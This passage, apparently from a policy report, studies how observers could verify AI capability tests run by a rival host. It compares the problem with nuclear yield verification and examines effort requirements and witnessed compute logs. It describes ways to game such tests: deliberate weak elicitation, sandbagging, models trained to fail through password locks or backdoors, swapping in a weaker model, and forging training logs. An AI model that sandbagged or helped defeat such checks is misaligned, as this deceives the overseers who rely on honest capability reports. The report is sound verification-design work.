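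American analysts had worked out this relation mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan weakens them less, so an explosion there looks bigger than the same explosion in Nevada. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes the same problem in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an American explosion in Alaska with an announced yield of 80.

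When the limit took effect, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. In 1977 its scientific panel conceded that the estimates needed a correction for the rock, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate any Soviet test. The smaller correction made legal tests near the limit look like violations. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

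Van der Vink and Paine accuse officials who opposed a complete test ban of exaggerating the uncertainty to delay one. Their account is partisan, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was running its own verification project with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. But the technical point does not depend on anyone's motives. Even with the best correction for the rock, the estimated yields of a few Soviet tests were above the 150-kiloton limit, though all were within the scatter expected from legal explosions.

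Observers of an AI test could repeat the mistake of applying the Nevada formula in Kazakhstan if they assume that the host's model responds to elicitation as their own models do. They may then accuse a host that has tested honestly.

### Measuring yield with a cable

The Reagan administration wanted to measure large Soviet tests on site with an American method called CORRTEX. A team lowers a cable into a *satellite hole*, about ten metres from the hole that holds the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and a recorder tracks how fast the cable shortens. A bigger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the team can calculate the yield if it knows the rock's properties and the distances.

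The distances have to be very exact. In the formula described by Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, the shock wave's distance from the bomb grows as time to the power 0.475, and both distance and time scale with the cube root of the yield. If R is the distance at time t, W the yield and k a constant, then

R = k × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475.

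At any given time, the distance R therefore varies as the yield W to the power 0.175, so the estimated yield varies as R to the power 5.7. A 1% error in the distance produces an error of nearly 6% in the yield. For explosions near the limit, van der Vink and Paine estimate that a one-metre error changes the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons.

American officials called the method "direct" and therefore more accurate than seismic readings. Lamb rejects the distinction because both methods infer the yield from how the ground moves. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, also concluded that the cable would not do much better than well-calibrated seismic stations. Van der Vink directed the study and Lamb worked on it as a contractor, so these critics were not independent of each other. But when a congressional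 committee asked for technical evidence against the study, the administration produced none.

### The two explosions of 1988

The Soviet Union proposed joint experiments in April 1987. It first suggested that each side bring its own bomb to the other's test site. The visitors would then have known roughly what yield to expect from the bomb's design, and could have checked both methods against it. In an AI version, the observers would bring a model whose capability they already knew. The two governments decided against having visitors bring bombs and used the host's bomb at each site. They had no independent figure for the yield, so for the experiment they agreed to treat the reading from a second cable, in the same hole as the bomb, as the true yield.

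Twenty specialists from each side visited the other's test site in January 1988. At the Moscow summit that spring, the governments signed an agreement on the experiment, 105 pages long with its annex. In June they exchanged yields, seismic records and geological data for five earlier tests each, which helped both sides calibrate their seismic formulas.

The first explosion, on 17 August in Nevada, had a planned yield of about 140 kilotons. Measurements from the American cables put the yield at about 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the treaty limit, while seismic measurements put it at about 140. The State Department said that the test had complied with the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that Washington's preferred method had indicated an American violation. Lamb calculates that if the true yield was 140 kilotons and the method was as accurate as the State Department claimed,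 a single reading above 160 should happen only about one time in 40.

The second explosion followed on 14 September at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The White House said that day that the experiments had demonstrated the effectiveness of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). Better evidence came later from *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989), which used two kinds of seismic wave to estimate the yield at 113 kilotons, close to the on-site measurements. Sykes and Ekstrom used calibration curves from earlier work rather than fitting their formula to the on-site result. Two methods with different weaknesses had given nearly the same yield, though one explosion cannot establish the accuracy of either.

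According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the experiment gave scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories their first chance to work together and made ratification of the treaty possible in 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the personal contact had mattered more than the measuring procedures.

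### How the host could lower the reading

The cable registers only the shallowest point at which a pressure wave has crushed it, so a host could bias the reading by changing what surrounds the bomb. The bomb and its measuring equipment sit in a canister that can be 15 metres long. A long canister can produce a cylindrical shock wave rather than a spherical one, so the cable registers only part of the yield. In a tunnel, energy may reach and destroy the cable before the shock wave arrives. Van der Vink and Paine report that placing the bomb at one end of its canister can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four, and that different materials inside the canister can add errors of 20–30%.

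A host could do any of this without touching the visitors' instruments, and it could give a respectable reason. Weapons designers do need room for their equipment, much as AI testers have good reasons to use a plain harness. Lamb wanted more research on how someone might distort a reading, though he did not accuse either side of trying to.

Negotiators dealt with the problem in a protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, which took effect with it in 1990. The protocol defines a standard layout in great detail. The main conditions for a test in a vertical shaft are these:

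| What could distort the reading | What the 1990 protocol requires |
|---|---|
| A large canister | A canister no more than 12 metres long and 3 metres across |
| Energy escaping up pipes and cable channels | A barrier at least 1 metre thick on top of the canister, with openings of no more than 0.5 square metres in total |
| Empty space around the canister | Filling at least 60% as dense as the surrounding rock |
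| An uncertain distance between bomb and cable | A satellite hole 11 metres from the bomb's hole, give or take 3, which the visitors may survey themselves |
| Unfamiliar rock | Rock samples from up to ten depths that the visitors choose |

The host drilled both holes, kept "exclusive control" of the test, and did not have to wait if the visitors' equipment broke down, unless the host had caused the problem. But the visitors installed and ran their own instruments, and nothing else could go into the satellite hole. The host's staff could only enter the channels that carried the visitors' cables while the visitors watched.

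Some weapons research would not fit the standard layout, so the protocol allowed exceptions. If the host planned a non-standard test above 50 kilotons, the visitors could demand a *reference test* with the standard layout. They could measure the reference test on site and then compare the two explosions' seismic signals, recorded from a distance. The host therefore could not use an odd layout to keep the visitors from getting a good measurement for comparison.

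Negotiators also considered that a host might declare only small tests. Visitors normally had the right to use the cable only if the host planned a yield of more than 50 kilotons. But if the host held fewer than two such tests in any of the first five years, the visitors could still measure two of its largest tests from that year.

These rules limited the bias but did not remove it, since van der Vink and Paine's factor of three or four applies even within the standard layouts. Seismic readings were a useful second check because the arrangement of the canister affects them much less, and because the host has no control over a station in another country. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, studied 96 Soviet explosions using worldwide magnitude data and recordings from Scotland, Canada, India, Australia, Norway and West Germany. They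 could compare the explosions very precisely, but to convert the comparison into kilotons they had to rely on a single explosion from 1965, whose yield they took to be 111 kilotons from published figures on its crater and depth. A few trustworthy on-site measurements would have helped them calibrate the others.

### Chemical samples taken by the inspected state

The host does more of the work under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, than in the nuclear tests, where the visitors held the instrument. International inspectors can ask for samples at a site, but staff of the inspected state or facility normally take them, in the inspectors' presence. The inspectors can analyse the samples with approved equipment they have brought, or send them to outside laboratories that have passed proficiency tests.

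The host can clean a pipe before the inspectors arrive, or scrape the sample from the cleanest corner. Its effort matters somewhat, because a careless sample may miss a residue. But whether the residue is there doesn't depend on how much the host wants to find it, and inspectors who object to the sampling can ask for another sample.

In an AI test, the host's engineers would likewise do the work while observers watched and chose some of the questions. After an arms-control test, however, a vial can leave the site, and a laboratory with no stake in the answer can examine it with the best methods available. Outsiders could examine a model this way only if the host handed over the weights. Transcripts would not be enough, because they record only what the testers got the model to do.

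### Missiles counted by what their owner had tested

SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but the US Senate never approved, limited launchers for missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile in its silo carried, so the negotiators counted launchers by type. If a country had tested a type of launcher with multiple-warhead missiles, every launcher of that type counted towards the limit, whatever missile it held.

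The other side watched flight tests from outside with its own satellites, radar and listening posts. The host's most important choice was whether to hold a test at all. A missile type counted as a multiple-warhead type only if it had flown with multiple warheads, which gave the host a reason not to test.

A capability trigger would reward weak testing in the same way. The temptation was limited for missiles because a general was unlikely to rely on a multiple-warhead missile that had never flown, and because long-range flight tests are hard to hide. Both restraints are weaker for an AI developer, which can test its systems in private.

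The rule is more useful after a successful test. Once a missile type had flown with multiple warheads, the owner could not exclude a launcher from the count by arguing that it held a single-warhead missile. The parties to an AI agreement could similarly decide that once a model has reached the trigger, by any method, it and its close relatives count as above it from then on. The host would then gain nothing from a low score on a later test. Such a rule would not help with a model whose capability nobody had ever shown.

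### What carries over to AI tests

Several of the nuclear rules have plausible AI versions. The parties can fix conditions such as the harness, the token budget and the number of attempts in advance, so that the host cannot choose the set-up that gives the lowest score. If the host insists on an unusual harness, the observers can require a second run with the agreed one. If the host declares that none of its models is near the trigger, the observers can still have the right to a test of its most capable ones. All these rules leave the host in control of the test, as the 1990 protocol did.

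Foreign observers at nuclear tests could also measure what they needed without learning much about the bomb. Electrical equipment near an explosion can pick up a pulse that reveals sensitive details of the weapon's design, so American engineers built CORRTEX to avoid recording it. In an AI test, however, observers need to see the elicitation methods the host wants to hide in order to judge the score.

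The comparison is weakest on the purpose of the tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the size of explosions, not the size of the bombs that a country could build. A host that deliberately kept a test to 100 kilotons complied, even if it knew how to build a bomb five times as large. Both countries knew how to build bombs that large. Before the limit took effect, the United States tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times the threshold, and American officials assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same. A deliberately weak AI test, however, is evasion, because the duties depend on what the model can do at its best.

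Another difference is that seismic errors could raise or lower the estimated size of an explosion, while weak elicitation only lowers a model's score. Even when seismic estimates could be off by a factor of two, a 300-kiloton explosion had only about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and the error could just as easily make it look like 600. A government that wanted to cheat therefore could not rely on a low estimate, whereas a host that tests its model badly can decide roughly how much to lower the score.

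The most important difference is that an explosion releases its energy whether or not the host wants it measured. Visitors can measure it from the way the shock wave crushes their cable, and a station in Norway can detect the tremor. An AI test result depends on the host's effort. In the earlier example, the model solves 2 exercises instead of 13 if the testers stop before fine-tuning. Even if visitors recorded every computation in the building with perfect instruments, they would have no measurement of the other 11.

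## What written effort requirements can demand

The 1990 protocol could require a barrier at least 1 metre thick because anyone can measure thickness, but there is no comparable unit for elicitation. Regulators, AI companies and testing institutes have nevertheless started to write down how hard a tester must try. Their rules suggest what could go into an *effort requirement*, a written minimum of staff, time, compute or methods that a test must meet to count.

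### The EU's Code of Practice

The most detailed rules are in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). This part of the Code covers the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Independent experts prepared the Code, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was to begin enforcing the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or ordering recalls.

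Companies that sign the Code promise elicitation that is at least "state of the art", which the Code's glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. Their techniques must minimise under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. The elicitation must at least match what attackers in the relevant scenario could achieve, and it must match the tools and software that customers are likely to use with the model. An appendix lists what the test team needs.

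| Subject | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Staff | Technical skill combined with knowledge of the danger. Suggested qualifications are a PhD or equivalent experience, a published or widely used test method, or three years' relevant work |
| Access | The model's internal activity and written reasoning where appropriate, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the test. At least 20 business days suits most cases |
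| Compute | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats |
| Engineering | Enough support to find and fix bugs and refusals that lower the score |
| Outsiders | Tests by independent evaluators as well, with some exceptions |

The figures of 20 days and three years are only examples, and for most other items the Code requires whatever is "adequate". A regulator can apply that standard because it can question a company and compare its answers and practices with those of other companies, but rival governments would argue about what the word means.

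One of the Code's exceptions would be dangerous in a treaty. A company does not need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that has already gone through the full process. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, so a low score helps the company avoid a more thorough test. The Code also requires a safety margin and no other known reason for concern, but a host under the same rule would still have one more reason to make its model score low.

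In *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the Code's elicitation standard with what eight developers had reported about their testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several techniques. The institute found no techniques described by Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. These companies may have done work they did not describe, but American observers of a Chinese test would start out knowing little about the developer's normal practice.

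Practice also varied among the companies that did report it. In hacking tests, OpenAI gave GPT-5 12 attempts at each challenge, while Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve a challenge 46% of the time in 12 attempts and 92% of the time in 50. A host could choose 12 attempts and truthfully say that a leading company had done the same.

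### What the companies promise in their own frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI also have their own frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to share what it finds. The rules for its risk reports prescribe no elicitation technique, budget or number of hours. For each danger, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that it has contained the risk. The company acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment.

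The first version of the policy was more rigid. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it tied required safeguards to defined capability levels, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Requiring an argument instead gives a company more room to use its judgement, but somebody has to decide whether the argument is strong enough. Anthropic would like third parties to do this and wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. Two rival states would have to find a judge they both accept.

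The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU rules, is closer to what a treaty needs. The framework treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do (in the earlier notation, S cannot exceed C). But OpenAI also uses some tests to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, which a lower bound cannot do unless the elicitation was good. To compensate, OpenAI relies on safety margins, expert testing and what it calls "holistic judgment", none of which observers could check against a written standard.

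OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis for how the company manages the most serious risks, but the company was rewriting it in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A treaty that simply referred to a developer's own framework would let the developer change the treaty's standard.

### Evidence that testers tried

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI institute made an earlier attempt to set out in writing how to prove effort. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It is for a developer who wants to argue that a model is too weak at hacking to add unacceptable risk. The argument fails if the testers did not draw out what the model can do, so the developer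 has to show that they did.

The developer would document the elicitation and give the record and the transcripts to an independent reviewer. Goemans and colleagues add some indirect evidence, such as showing that the testers followed outside guidelines and that auditors approved the company's quality management. The testers can also watch public leaderboards to keep up with the best techniques, and fine-tune the model. They should keep improving prompts, software and training until they see no more avoidable failures and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they stop only when they know of no approach that would predictably make a large difference.

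Goemans and colleagues admit two weaknesses that matter a great deal between states. Some people who find better techniques have reason to keep them secret, so public leaderboards lag behind. A state may also have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities, and could get more out of the model by fine-tuning it than they did. Goemans and colleagues were thinking of a state that attacks with a company's model, but in a host-run test, the state with the private database may be the host. It could fine-tune the model on public data in front of the observers, then on its own data after they leave.

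They suggest setting the threshold low enough that a model that passes would still be harmless if it improved somewhat after the test. This helps if the shortfall is moderate, but not if the host stops after the first round of testing. The model in the earlier example then solves only 2 exercises and would stay below almost any threshold.

### A test team as able as the attacker

The EU's rule that elicitation should match the attackers' skill resembles an idea in Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from Redwood Research. Clymer suggests using a *bounding adversary*, a test team that stands in for the people a developer worries about and is at least as dangerous. If the team cannot make the model do serious harm, those people cannot either. Whether a team qualifies depends on how its labour and skills compare with theirs. Clymer's example is a red team of 100 full-time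 contractors, who outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and are probably more skilled.

The comparison becomes harder as the attackers grow stronger. Clymer doubts that a developer could assemble a team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which keeps inventing methods. He suggests repeating the test as methods improve. Retesting works only while the model stays on secure servers, because nobody can recall a stolen or published copy after a later test goes badly. This is a reason for an agreement to set an expiry date on each low score.

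If an agreement is mainly about what terrorists might do with the model, the observers could judge the host's team fairly well from its size and experience. If it also covers what the host's own army might do, the team has to be as good as the army's best hackers. The host would have to assign those hackers to the test, and the observers would have to know who they are.

Even a test by a large and skilled team doesn't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities if the team would rather fail. The host's testers may know that their government wants the model to do badly, whereas a terrorist who stole it would want it to work. Goemans and colleagues note a related problem in studies where volunteers try to cause simulated harm with an AI model's help. The results depend partly on whether the volunteers are as determined as a real attacker. An agreement can specify the number of testers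 and their qualifications, but it can hardly specify how determined they must be.

One way around this is to compare what teams achieve. Anthropic plans for its own testers to find more ways past its models' safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws. The outsiders want to succeed, so their results set a standard that a half-hearted team would fail to meet. Anthropic can make this comparison because it lets outsiders attack the same safeguards. A host could offer an open-weight model for such a contest, but a team that did well in it could still hold back on the secret model.

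### Inputs, methods and results

The simplest requirements set minimums for staff, days and computing power. Observers can check staff and days with CVs and a calendar, and perhaps computing power with a witnessed log. A reluctant host could meet the staff and time requirements by having an engineer and a virologist, each with three years' experience, spend 20 days rewording the same prompts. It could use up a large computing budget by repeating one weak run hundreds of times. In ARC Prize's tests of Astra, the most expensive run had the second-lowest score. Minimums are still worth having because a host with enough guaranteed time could not use lack of time as an excuse. In the auditing game, the blue team missed Oak's hidden hacking skill partly because it ran out of time to set up the right training.

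An agreement can also list *methods* that the testers must use, and its drafters have plenty of existing text to copy. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that covers tools, prompts, obvious failures and ways of combining several copies of a model. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. It also calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and leaves the more creative elements as evolving norms, which a treaty could not enforce.

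In July 2026, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, Britain and the EU but not China, issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. This shared guidance tells evaluators to record every setting they tried, what they discarded and why. Such a record would help observers see, for example, that a team had tried forty prompts but no fine-tuning. The guidance is for outside evaluators running automatically graded tests and leaves red-teaming to other documents.

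The International Network also recommends that testers try out their methods on one set of questions and report the score on another. This suits a host-run test, because the observers could keep the second set secret until the end. As a starting point, the guidance puts 70–80% of the questions in the first set and the rest in the second. With 20 hacking exercises, the second set might have only five. Suppose the trigger is solving at least half the exercises, and a well-elicited model has a 65% chance of solving each one, independently of the others. The model would fall below the trigger about 5% of the time with all 20 exercises, but about 24% of the time with five. The parties would need many more exercises to keep a dangerous model from staying below the trigger by chance.

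A host can use every method on a list but use them badly. Fine-tuning is the easiest to spoil. Redwood Research points out that models may do worse when they imitate humans than when they use strategies that suit them. On one set of AI research tasks, models checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. A host could therefore train its model on correct solutions by respected specialists and still get a poor result, while observers would see good data and a real training run.

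Lists also go out of date. The EU avoids this with the open standard of "state of the art", but observers can only hold a host to techniques they know about. A better rule might require the host to use in the test whatever its engineers have recently used to improve a model on similar work. This builds on the comparison that inspectors inside a company could make between its test teams and its product teams. The rule would require nothing where the company has never tried to make its models good at the dangerous task.

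The remaining option is to demand a result, so that the host cannot comply just by keeping busy. The agreement could require testers to continue until scores level off. But a plateau shows only the limit of the methods tried, and a team that tries only weak methods will reach one soonest. The agreement could instead require the host's team to find a capability that the observers already know the model has. Success would show that the team can elicit capabilities well, but a host that recognised the check could try hard only on that part of the testing.

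Observers could easily add a less ambitious requirement, that the host's set-up roughly reproduce scores published by the developer or others before the official test begins. The International Network advises evaluators to make this check because a faulty set-up can weaken a model without anyone noticing. The check would expose a crippled harness, an overly tight token cap or the substitution of a weaker model. But a host could reproduce the public scores and then make less effort on the tests involving viruses.

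### Presuming the capability

If the host does not meet these requirements, the observers could try to prove that it held back on purpose, but that is hard. The agreement could instead presume that the model has the capability until the host shows adequate effort. The duties tied to that capability would then apply without anyone having to accuse the host of bad faith.

OpenAI already applies something similar to itself. Its governance framework describes how the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. ChatGPT Agent's "High" rating in biology is one example. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests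 and expert assessments.

These cases show that a developer can act quickly on a presumption. They are weaker evidence that this would happen under a treaty, because OpenAI itself decided when the doubt was large enough to act on. In Astra's case, it also had test results that pointed towards danger. A host that tested with weak effort would have no such results, and the doubt would come from its rival.

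The earlier numbers show how strictly observers would have to apply a presumption. Take a host that knows its model has the capability, and suppose again that honest testers find it 90% of the time and slack ones 30%. With honest effort, the host expects to lose 0.9L. With slack effort, it loses L if the test happens to find the capability, and also if the observers reject the low score. Let r be the share of slack low scores that they reject. If they accept every honest one, slackness stops paying when

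0.3 × L + 0.7 × r × L > 0.9 × L,

which means that r must be above 6/7, or about 86%. If they also reject a quarter of honest low scores, it must be above 89%.

That catch rate is far higher than the 30% needed with a penalty of twice the loss. But it should be much easier to achieve, because observers can reject a score by pointing to a condition the host failed to meet, whereas to impose a penalty they must show that the host's testers held back. The two can also be combined, using the presumption for incomplete tests and the penalty for proven cheating.

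A presumption lets the host accept the duties without a test, so it never has to reveal how capable its model is. Since L includes what the host loses by revealing this, some governments may prefer to have their models presumed dangerous. The agreement would lose only the information that the test would have provided.

If observers could reject any test as inadequate, a rival could abuse the rule to keep a harmless model under restrictions while its own companies caught up. Of the 1,000 models in the earlier example, 600 lack the capability. If observers wrongly rejected a quarter of the honest tests of those 600 models, 150 harmless models would be subject to the duties. Observers might also keep asking for additional methods in order to learn what the host knows.

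Several rules would limit the abuse. Observers could be required to name the condition the host missed and an extra run that would satisfy them, and to raise all their objections at once, by a deadline after which the host's score stands. Until then, the host might have to guard the model closely and delay its release, but could go on training others. The host would also learn something about the observers' own methods from each request for a run, which would discourage requests meant to extract secrets but also honest objections.

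Reciprocal testing gives two countries reason to be fair only if both have models near the trigger. If one is clearly ahead, its models will face most of the tests and objections. A panel from neutral countries could settle disputes, but few people outside the leading companies know enough about elicitation, and many of those who do have worked for one side. The risk of abuse is therefore real, though a strict limit on objections reduces the possible delay from indefinite to a few weeks. A government that believes a few weeks could decide the race would still refuse to agree.

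### A sample clause

The following draft combines the more useful requirements. Its numbers are only illustrative.

1. A score below the trigger counts only if:
   - (a) the host used every elicitation method that the developer had used on similar tasks in the past 12 months, including its harness and training recipe;
   - (b) the same set-up came within 3 percentage points of the model's best published scores on three public benchmarks that the observers chose;
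   - (c) the host fine-tuned the model on at least 300 solved exercises and then tested it on exercises that the observers had kept secret;
   - (d) the host raised the token budget until two doublings in a row added no solved exercise; and
   - (e) the observers could read, on the host's premises, a record of every setting tried and the transcript of every official run.
2. Until a score counts, the parties treat the model as having reached the trigger.
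3. Observers who reject a score must do so within 10 working days. They must name each condition that the host missed and up to three further runs that would meet them. If the host completes those runs within 20 working days and the model stays below the trigger, the score counts.

The invented model from earlier solves 2 exercises at first, 7 with tools and repeated attempts, and 13 after fine-tuning. The host wants the score to stay below the trigger of 10.

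| What the host does | What happens under the clause |
|---|---|
| Stops after the first round, with 2 solved | The score does not count, because the host did no fine-tuning |
| Uses a plain harness although its product engineers have a better one | Observers can reject the score if they see the product code, or if the public benchmark scores come out too low |
| Fine-tunes on 300 correct solutions that suit the model badly, and reaches 9 | The score counts unless the observers can name a better training run |
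| Has never developed a good method for this kind of task | Condition (a) has no effect, and the score counts if the host meets the others |
| Keeps its best methods in a military laboratory | The clause covers only the developer, and observers could not check a wider rule |

For hacking exercises, the observers could narrow the third gap by supplying the solved exercises themselves. They would be much less willing to do this for biological weapons, because good training examples would teach the host's model, and perhaps its staff, something dangerous. The observers would still depend on the host to show them the product code and a complete record, so condition (a) would need the kind of access METR has at Anthropic.

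The clause forces a slack host to do more work and produce a higher score before that score counts. In the example, the lowest score the host can get away with rises from 2 to about 9. Nobody has measured how far a reluctant team could hold down a score under such rules, so the real figure might be lower. But if the clause does raise the minimum, a lower trigger becomes useful again. With the trigger at 6, as in the earlier discussion of falsified tests, the host could no longer pass by stopping early, and its poor fine-tuning would still leave the model at about 9. However, the duties would also apply to models whose best possible score is between 6 and 9, and their developers would have a fair complaint.

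## What witnessed compute logs can prove

Several conditions in the sample clause depend on a record of what the host's engineers did, and a host that wants a low score could falsify that record. A *witnessed compute log* records the work chips do during a test, and observers either help make the log or can check it afterwards. Since 2021, researchers have studied how a developer could prove what went into a training run, mostly to settle who owns a model or to police very large runs. Their methods could expose many false records of fine-tuning, but they help much less when the host fine-tunes a model poorly and records the work accurately.

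### What goes into the log

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the computer shows the model a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly. Before anyone else can repeat part of the run, the developer has to save the weights at regular intervals, as *checkpoints*, along with whatever else determines the next step. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls the full record a training transcript. For a fine-tuning run in a host-run test, it would need roughly these entries:

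| Entry | What it records | What observers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | The number of chips times the hours they ran | Whether the declared work accounts for the machines' time |
| Checkpoints | The weights, saved every few steps | Whether training from one checkpoint leads to the next |
| Data fingerprints | The examples, in the order the model saw them | Whether the host used the examples it declared |
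| Code version and settings | The training program and choices such as the *learning rate*, the size of each adjustment | Whether the host used the method it declared |
| Random seeds | The numbers that start the computer's random choices | Whether a re-run makes the same choices |

A fingerprint here is a *hash*, a short string that a public formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash. So the host can hand over hashes during the run and keep the files. If the observers later ask for a file, it has to match the hash they already hold, so the host cannot rewrite the log once it learns what they want to check.

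A re-run needs more than the saved weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also saves the training program's running averages of past adjustments, its place in the data and the state of its random-number generator. If any of these is missing, a re-run can take a different path even though the weights look plausible.

### Metering the machines

A host could log one run and secretly do another on the same chips, so observers need their own instruments. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes *network taps*, simple devices that read the traffic between machines and give the observers only hashes of it. The host stores the traffic and must later bring a randomly chosen part to an isolated computer, which checks that part against the hashes and releases only the kind of answer both sides have agreed on. Nobody can reprogram the taps,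 so there is little for either side to hack. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for such a device.

Power meters offer a cruder check. Suppose observers estimate from the readings that the test machines worked for 10,000 chip-hours, while the logged steps should have taken 9,500. The other 500 could be start-up time and crashes, or a run that nobody logged. It is hard to know how long the logged steps should have taken. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained the same small model with two sets of software. On one machine with eight chips, standard software processed 288,000 tokens a second and a slower, easily audited version about 42,000. A host that claimed the slow speed but worked at the fast one could use about 85% of the chips' time for unlogged work. Observers would have to run some of the logged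 code to measure its speed, and the host could still have made that code slow on purpose.

### Checking that it is the declared model

Comparing hashes of the declared and tested models is only as reliable as the computer that calculates them. If the host owns that computer, the host can report the strong model's hash while running a weaker one. Shavit proposes that the chip's built-in software copy the weights in its memory at random moments, because a host that knew the moment could swap the weights just before it. The hashes can also differ for innocent reasons. For example, a developer may serve its customers a compressed copy of the model.

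Trusted execution environments could do the same job. The protected chip would produce a signed statement of which code and weights it ran, and Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the statement from the evaluation with one from ordinary use or training. Companies can already use this technology with each other. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined, in which the parties jointly inspected code, then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks such protection is probably good enough for commercial secrets but would not count on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. The low-trust draft adds that a state would have to trust the chip's whole supply chain, including a vendor under the other government's authority.

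Harack's alternative for great powers is a neutral data centre that both sides guard. The host would bring in the model files, a computer there would confirm that they match the hashes from the test, and the checks would run on site. Observers could have the model repeat a few of the test's exercises and compare its answers with those in the log. This would let them detect a swapped model without trusting the host's chips, but the host would have to send its weights outside its own facilities, though only to the jointly guarded site.

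A matching hash shows that the test used a specific file, but the developer may have a stronger model, or may have trained this one to fail a month before the test. A log covering the model's earlier training would help with the second possibility, because training to fail would appear as an extra stage or a gap, though perhaps a very small one. A password lock is much the same thing as a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a certain input sets off, and Donaghy and colleagues cite research in which a few data points were enough to plant a backdoor.

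### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of checking a training log by repeating parts of it. The developer saves checkpoints and records the data used between them. A checker repeats the steps from one checkpoint with the same data and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. To save work, the checker repeats only the steps between checkpoints where the weights changed most, on the theory that a forged log will contain sudden jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computing as honest training.

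Other researchers soon claimed to have forged logs with less computing. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that those forgeries worked only when the checker used lenient settings. They then built their own, which worked under different settings and took a fraction of the computing. Their forgeries exploited two weaknesses. Two honest runs on ordinary chips never match exactly, so the checker has to accept small differences, and a forger can hide false steps among them. A forger who knows the rule for choosing which segments to repeat can also steer the checker towards ones that will pass. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how training works.

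Those forgers had stolen a model and had no log. A host would be a stronger opponent, because it has the true log to work from and, as Shavit points out, a state may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the run cost.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two ways to make forgery harder. First, the developer calculates the random seed from a hash of all the data, so altering a single example would reorder the whole set. Second, models do unusually well on examples they have just seen, so the model at a checkpoint should do unusually well on the batch logged just before it. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this second check exposed invented checkpoints and runs that had skipped data. Checking 1% of the data would take only about 1.3% as much compute as the training.

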